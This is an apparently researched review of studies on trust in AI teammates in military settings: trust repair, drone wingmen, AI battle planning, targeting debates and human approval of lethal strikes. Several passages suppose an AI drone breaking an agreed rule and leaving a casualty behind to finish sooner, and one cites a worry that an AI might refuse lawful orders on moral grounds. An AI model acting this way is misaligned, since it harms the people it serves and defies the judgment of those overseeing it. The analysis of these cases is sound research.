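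An AI's violation can also affect how people see their human teammates. In the forty-team experiment by Schelble and colleagues, an unethical AI lowered trust in the team as a whole. In Harris's story, trust in the whole group fell from 5.3 out of 7 to 4.3 after Vero's violation and stayed there after its response. Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues found in their conference paper that the AI's conduct mostly did not affect trust in the other human, but people were less fearful and sceptical of that person when the AI behaved ethically. The medic might wonder whether the operator knew about the drone's rule and said nothing.

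Trust may be harder to repair with a group than with an individual, as it was in experiments by Kim and colleagues that Harris describes. When people discussed an offender as a group first, the discussion affected their individual judgements, but when they judged alone first, it did not affect repair. A team reviewing the drone's act could have each member write down, before anyone speaks, whether they would fly it again. That would not stop distrust from spreading, but it would show how many members already distrusted the drone before the discussion.

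### Remedies for errors and for violations

There is reasonable evidence that an apology that accepts blame helps restore trust after an error. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites experiments in which a robot that attributed a failure to itself regained more trust than one that denied it, and in some conditions denial did worse than no attempt at repair. The evidence is not entirely consistent. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors worked best and admitting a lack of integrity worked worst. Kox's partner combined these approaches in one message by admitting a failure and naming the faulty sensor. In practice, an AI teammate should give the true cause of an error, especially if the cause is a part a technician can replace.

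The timing of a repair attempt also matters. *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of the building when it tried to repair trust right after its violation than when it waited until the emergency. Promises can help repair trust, but they are riskier than simpler attempts. According to research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI*, trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler attempt at repair. So a drone with a sensor known to miss casualties at dusk should not promise to find the next one.

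No remedy has comparable support after an ethical violation. Apologies and denials did not restore trust in the most direct tests, and an explanation seems to help only if it shows that the act was an accident or had a good reason. Kargarnovin and colleagues recommend that AI teammates make their reasoning and corrective actions visible when trust is under threat, and avoid social cues that raise expectations the AI cannot meet. A warm, remorseful voice may be such a cue, because it suggests that the AI can feel remorse, and another violation will make that seem false.

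A demonstrated correction is the most promising option that these experiments did not test. Engineers could find the rule that made the drone save battery, remove it, and replay yesterday's flight for the medic, along with new cases that they did not use in making the correction. The pilots whom Lopez and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as parents of a developing machine, and they wanted evidence of improvement before they would trust it again. People can never inspect or replace a human comrade's priorities in this way, so research on trust between people may underestimate how far trust in a machine can recover. But the correction may be harder than this example suggests, because a modern AI's priorities often do not depend on a single rule that an engineer can delete.

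Until the team knows that a correction works, it can lower the drone's autonomy instead of trying to raise the medic's trust. The drone could still carry blood to casualties she names.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

To find out whether trust is hard to repair after an ethical violation, researchers need to hold the harm constant and vary its cause. The search game that Khavas and colleagues proposed, with an incompetent or selfish robot, is good at holding the harm constant because both kinds of robot harm the team equally. Each round, before seeing the robot's results, the player must decide whether to add them to the team's score or discard them, which shows whether the player relies on the robot while there is still something to lose.

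A fuller version could use a rescue mission in which the participant and the AI first agree on rules, and the AI later leaves a casualty behind for one of three reasons:

- **Error:** its sensor failed to detect the casualty.
- **Violation:** it detected the casualty and broke an agreed rule in order to finish sooner.
- **Dilemma:** it could save only one of two people, the rules allowed either choice, and it did not choose the one the participant had said they would save.

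The AI would then stay silent, apologise, explain the true cause, or explain it and demonstrate a correction. The dilemma involves no fault to correct, so there the AI would demonstrate that it had adopted the participant's stated priority. After that, it would behave well for several missions, with regular opportunities to repeat what it did.

Three causes and four responses make 12 groups. Researchers would need about 64 people in each group, or 768 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. The forty-team experiment had 80 participants. Some participants should be soldiers, as in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022), which tested apologies for wrong advice during a simulated house search on one civilian and one military group.

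The researchers would measure capacity trust and moral trust before the first mission and after each one, so that they don't mistake a return to an already damaged level for recovery. They would also let participants delegate two jobs to the AI teammate, carrying supplies to a named casualty and choosing whom to help. If participants went back to letting the AI carry supplies but still chose whom to help themselves, capacity trust would have recovered without moral trust.

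If moral trust rose steadily after a violation even when the AI had stayed silent, good conduct would be enough to repair it and apologies would matter little. If moral trust rose only after a demonstration of what had been changed in the AI, armies would need engineers who can show a unit those changes. If it stayed low in every group while trust after errors recovered, a team should plan to keep moral decisions away from any AI teammate that has broken its rules even once.

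## Whether people will rely on AI in combat

A team that distrusts its drone can avoid leaving moral decisions to it only when a person is free to make them. Under fire, a medic may have only a few seconds to decide, no working radio and an order to use the drone anyway. Most participants in experiments on AI teammates were safe and had time to think, so soldiers in combat may behave differently.

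Researchers have come closest to combat by using military pilots, realistic simulators or money that participants could lose.

### One unreliable drone among several

The US Air Force wants more than 150 combat-capable drone wingmen by the end of the decade, according to Executive Gov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (2026). A pilot flying with several drones might lose trust in all of them when one malfunctions, which psychologists call the pull-down effect.

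Joseph Lyons, the Air Force scientist who argued against calling AI "ethical", and four colleagues tested this on 13 experienced fighter pilots (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*). Each pilot flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator, watching four drones for errors and choosing one to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone.

The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly when an unreliable one flew beside them, but the unreliable drone added to the pilots' workload. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no detectable difference.

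*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an earlier experiment in which students reacted differently. Each of 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. Students could accept a label or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time, while the other three were always right. Those who knew nothing about the drones' accuracy trusted all four about equally. Accuracy figures and feedback helped others single out the bad drone in their trust ratings, but the pull-down effect on their performance did not disappear.

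Pilots may be better at this because they are used to judging each wingman separately. However, a study of 13 people could easily miss a moderate effect, and Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the experiment. The result also applies only to faults in a single drone, not to faults in software all four share.

### First impressions in an F-16 simulator

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, had 28 people attack enemy air defences in an F-16 simulator with the help of four drones. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience.

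Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. Every mission had five radar signals, each from either a real target or a decoy. The drones combined their sensor readings into a confidence score, and a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could follow it or check each drone's readings first. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout.

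Trust averaged 3.8 in the missions where the advice started out good and 2.4 in those where it started out bad. Trust didn't change significantly when the advice improved or worsened partway through, but this finding is less certain because the paper gives conflicting accounts of the order of good and bad advice in two of the missions.

If it holds, first impressions could matter more in combat than in the simulator. Participants learned the truth about every target within minutes and still adjusted slowly. A crew that bombs a suspected radar site may not learn for days whether it was a decoy, so the AI's undeserved early reputation could last longer.

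### When people have something to lose

Shaw also used money to test the effect of risk. Thirty people each received $50. Some would lose $10 if they scored below a set mark, and others $40. Each participant worked with an AI teammate for seven minutes to keep enemies out of a no-fly zone. The two had four drones each and guarded separate areas, but the participant could cross into the AI's area and destroy enemies there.

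People with $40 at stake intervened more often in the AI's area and let fewer enemies through, but their scores were not significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on AI when the stakes are high, and so give themselves unnecessary work.

The scoring may explain why the extra work earned so little. The team gained 50 points when the AI destroyed a red enemy in its own area but only 30 when the participant did, and it lost 30 if the enemy got through. Suppose the participant never misses and *p* is the AI's chance of success. The two choices are worth the same when:

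*50p − 30(1 − p) = 30, so p = 0.75*

Some interventions that look wasteful in the game would be sensible in a battle. Under the game's rules, a participant should step in only if the AI has less than a 75 percent chance of succeeding. But if a missed enemy could kill a soldier's friends, she should step in whenever she is more likely to succeed than the AI and has nothing more urgent to do.

The risk of losing $40 is also a poor proxy for the risk of losing a friend. A debate in War on the Rocks concerned a claim that troops under fire wanted pilots with "skin in the game" overhead and were wary of uncrewed aircraft, even when they knew a person was flying them remotely. If that is right, they may be even warier of aircraft flown by AI.

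Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, moved the research into real aircraft. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres, without enemy fire, while a simulated AI appeared to control the plane. A system that helped them divide their attention raised their trust and performance and lowered their workload.

The pilots in these experiments did not have to make moral choices. The cadets who received moral advice and the medics who compared AI decision-makers did, but they were not in danger. Combat involves moral choices, danger and time pressure. The last two may affect reliance in opposite ways, because people in danger have a reason to check the machine, as Shaw's participants did, but have less chance to do so when they must act quickly.

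### Plans in under a minute

The Air Force has tested how much time AI can save battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to targets. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers and military operators spend two weeks building and testing tools for this work.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's own account of the third sprint, DASH-3, held in September 2025. Six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The teams' tools proposed courses of action, such as the route a bomber should take and the refuelling, cyber and reconnaissance support it would need. The table adds figures for the second sprint from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

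| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2: time to produce plans | About 16 minutes | About 8 seconds |
| DASH-2: number of plans | 3 | 10 |
| DASH-3: time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH-3: viable and tactically valid plans | 48% | 97% for the best tools |

The improvement in quality is striking because some of the AI's plans in DASH-2 would not have worked. For example, the AI sometimes chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. DASH-3 did not fully test whether the tools had overcome that weakness, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff instead introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

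The comparison also sets the best tools against typical people. Henley does not report how the average tool did, how many plans the judges assessed or what made a plan valid. The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent. The service says the AI was up to 90 percent faster, which would cut 19 minutes to nearly two, but the reported time is less than one minute. The tools were clearly much faster, but the 97 percent figure needs more evidence before a commander relies on it.

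Henley says trust rose steadily during the sprint but gives only participants' comments as evidence. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more, although she judged some of their plans to be only "about 80% solutions". She used them as drafts, which seems a sensible level of trust. An Air Force psychologist told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that operators said they would love to have the tools the next day.

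Combat pilots may be less enthusiastic when the AI is flying with them. The War Zone describes a DARPA cockpit test some years earlier in which a pilot switched off the AI because he was convinced it would endanger him.

The sprints have continued. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that the Air Force again saw faster decisions in a more recent experiment. According to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, officials designed the programme so that successful tools can move to the classified networks that operators use in real missions.

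### Why speed encourages reliance

Faster planning with AI could give people more time for moral judgement. Suppose a battle manager learns that enemy missile launchers will reach a town in 20 minutes. If her staff need 19 minutes to plan a strike, she has one minute to consider whether it could kill people in the farmhouses along the road. If an AI produces the plan in one minute, she has 19 minutes to consider that risk.

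She might not get that extra time, because her headquarters might send her more targets once it knows she can plan faster. If each plan takes a minute and each review takes another, she could approve ten strikes in those 20 minutes, but each would get no more thought than the single strike her staff would have planned by hand.

The Air Force has shown interest in using the time this way. Executive Gov reports that two AI systems in the 2025 sprints produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems within an hour. It also quotes the officer in charge on carrying out several attacks at once. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read them all. She would have to let the AI choose which ones she saw, so she would be relying on it before approving anything.

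Speed also makes it harder to reject a plan. She may think the AI's strike is too dangerous for the farmhouses, but planning another by hand takes 19 minutes, and by then the launchers will be in the town. Her other options are to accept the plan, ask the AI for another or do nothing, so she may accept it without trusting the AI. A drone that hands morally sensitive decisions to a person has the same problem. Even if its threshold for handing them over is correct, that helps little if the person has no time to think.

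Defence against drones leaves even less time. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, told a panel that trust is crucial when an operator has only seconds to respond. Hiatt wants people to start inside the loop and eventually move outside it. The trust he describes is confidence that a weapon will stop the drones cheaply, with little damage to anything else, and spare scarce interceptors. This is capacity trust, which may be all an operator needs against incoming drones over open ground.

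The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a five-second window for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive it, and it would not cover defences that must fire at once. Exempting those defences is understandable, because an operator who takes five seconds over each shot can approve only 12 in a minute, so if 20 drones arrive in that minute, eight get through. For other attacks, five seconds might stop an operator from approving by reflex, but it would not be long enough to find out, for example, who lives in a targeted farmhouse.

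### How the Air Force hopes to earn trust

The Air Force is trying to prepare people before they face such decisions. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. The service's senior enlisted leader has assembled about 100 people to work on AI literacy and ethical questions, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026).

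Pilots want experience as well as classes. In The War Zone's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, a US Navy instructor says pilots must be able to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary until 2025, thinks simulations and exercises will be key. An exercise can repeat a rare failure many times, which helps calibrate capacity trust. It could also stage a moral dilemma and let pilots see what the drone does, though they might still disagree about whether it chose well.

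Another part of Shaw's research suggests that agreeing on goals and roles can also build trust. Sixty people played a ship-defence game with a partner they believed to be either a person or an AI. Beforehand, some agreed on goals and roles with their partner, while others only played a cooperative puzzle game. The first group trusted their partner more and scored higher, whether they believed the partner was a person or an AI.

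Members of the best small army units know each other well enough to recognise one another in the dark by silhouette and gait, according to RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army of the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI. Soldiers learn this over months with the same people, and they would have less chance to get to know an AI whose software changes every few weeks.

In Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), Kendall also says that people should let AI decide whom to kill when it does this better than they do, provided they can be confident of that. He gives the example of a rifle range, where he expects AI to become perfect at deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets. On a range, someone has already decided which targets are hostile, so confidence earned there would not settle whether an AI should fire at a gunman in a doorway with a family behind him.

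### What the record shows about AI targeting

During the American war with Iran in 2026, a strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed at least 175 people, mostly children. The strike became central to the debate in Washington about AI targeting, where people often discuss established facts alongside suspicions.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| US forces used AI tools in the war | The head of US Central Command confirmed it |
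| US forces bombed the school by mistake | Pentagon investigators reached this preliminary conclusion, according to the New York Times |
| An AI targeting platform used outdated map data | Public reports say so, and three senators want an investigation |
| The Pentagon put speed ahead of safeguards | The senators infer this from the reported failures and from Pentagon policy |

The first two rows come from Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), which also describes a letter from more than 120 House Democrats asking whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked. The other two come from Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, which notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures. The senators also cited a report that false information from an AI had led to an aborted military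 operation.

If an AI did use an old map, the mistake was factual. The building had once been part of the neighbouring military base, so an officer with the same map might have approved the strike even after an hour's thought. A human check helps most when the person has other information, such as a recent photograph, and enough time to look at it. None of this reporting describes who approved the target, what they saw or how long they had, so nobody can tell from it whether anyone trusted an AI too much.

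In September the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on the subject, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Their warning is consistent with the arithmetic of fast planning, but it does not show what went wrong in Minab. In November Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out, in *Questions for Congress*, what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and civilian protection.

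According to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), Representative John McGuire raised the opposite worry at a discussion in April, that an AI might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. A soldier might trust such an AI more on moral grounds but count on it less as a teammate in a fight.

### A Ranger's case for human judgement

In August 2009, Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

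Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from this experience that people should still decide whether to kill in close ground combat. He would have welcomed an AI that pointed out contradictions in his information. But he thinks an AI only compares what it senses with patterns it has learned, while soldiers have to infer intent. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

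His story is better evidence for human responsibility than for human accuracy, since an experienced leader with several sources of information still made the mistake. Kendall could reply that a machine with a lower error rate would have spared the two Rangers. Ramos answers that more data and computing power will not give a machine judgement. That prediction is risky because AI has been improving quickly.

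He is more convincing when he describes war as deceptive. Enemies can study what a machine looks for and disguise themselves accordingly, so it may perform worse than its past record suggests. Human soldiers can be fooled too, but a trick that works on one drone may work on every drone with the same software.

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes one as saying "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators.

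Human approval takes time and a working connection, so an enemy that doesn't require it could gain an advantage. This argument is persuasive when 20 drones are a minute away, but much less so for a planned strike on a building that will still be there in an hour. Such an enemy also gains only if its AI hits the intended targets. A senior American special operations officer told troops to be careful that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it".

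Ramos and the British officials could agree on letting a machine shoot down drones over open ground. The decision is harder in a street full of civilians when jamming has cut the machine's link to its operators. If the machine stops when it loses the link, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. If it carries on, it has to make the judgements that Ramos wants to leave to people. A commander could let it attack only tanks and artillery once it loses contact, which would protect many civilians but also let enemies on foot escape. Whether to accept that trade-off is a moral decision that she would have to make in advance.

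### Relying on a machine under orders

Soldiers often have no choice about whether to use a machine. Military Times reports that the Pentagon has ordered the services to speed up their use of AI, even as their leaders admit doubts about fully trusting it. If the medic's commander orders her to send the drone before anyone searches on foot, she will send it every time, and the mission log will show complete reliance whether she trusts the drone or thinks it is useless.

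An order can't control how carefully she uses the drone. If she distrusts it, she may recheck every stretch of road and lose the time it was meant to save. Scielzo and Lin cite earlier research in which distrust led people to micromanage drones and perform worse. Or she might stop checking altogether, because the order seems to make the commander responsible for any mistake. Rules can also prevent reliance, for example by requiring a person to choose every target even when the operators are willing to leave that to the machine.

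Armies therefore need to measure trust separately from use. They could let soldiers refuse the AI during exercises and ask them why. A drone would need a better sensor if soldiers refused it because it misses casualties at dusk, but a different rule if they refused it because it would leave civilians behind.

Requiring people to rely on AI in combat could be fairer if it is clear who is responsible. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) proposes that the US military build its rules for lethal autonomous weapons around certification, authority, restriction and accountability. For an armed drone, this might mean that an operator must qualify to use it, a named officer is authorized to launch it, it must not attack near a hospital, and the officer answers for the result.

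An article in War on the Rocks argues that the Air Force should also give operators a manual that explains their responsibility for an AI's behaviour as conditions change. Without one, they have no reason to trust the AI. Another War on the Rocks article notes that the White House's June memorandum requires autonomous systems to "respect the chain of command". That would make the machine answerable to officers, but a soldier also needs to know when she may refuse its advice.

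### Rules before research

Researchers have barely studied how operators decide to use lethal autonomous weapons. Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025) screened 642 publications for their review, *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, and found none that directly examined how operators in the field make this decision. Most of the publications dealt with governance, design or development. The review lists training, organisational culture and operational demands among the subjects that need study.

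Governments may set the rules before anyone fills these gaps. They have agreed at UN talks to draft rules on autonomous weapons but have not decided whether those rules will be binding.

If the drafters require a person to approve each attack, they will need to know how much time that person needs. Researchers could find out by giving trained operators a mix of sound and mistaken targets, with five seconds, one minute or 20 minutes to review each. Some mistakes should be factual, such as a target chosen from an old map, and others moral, such as a lawful target with a family next door. The results would show how many mistakes of each kind people catch, and whether extra time helps with both.
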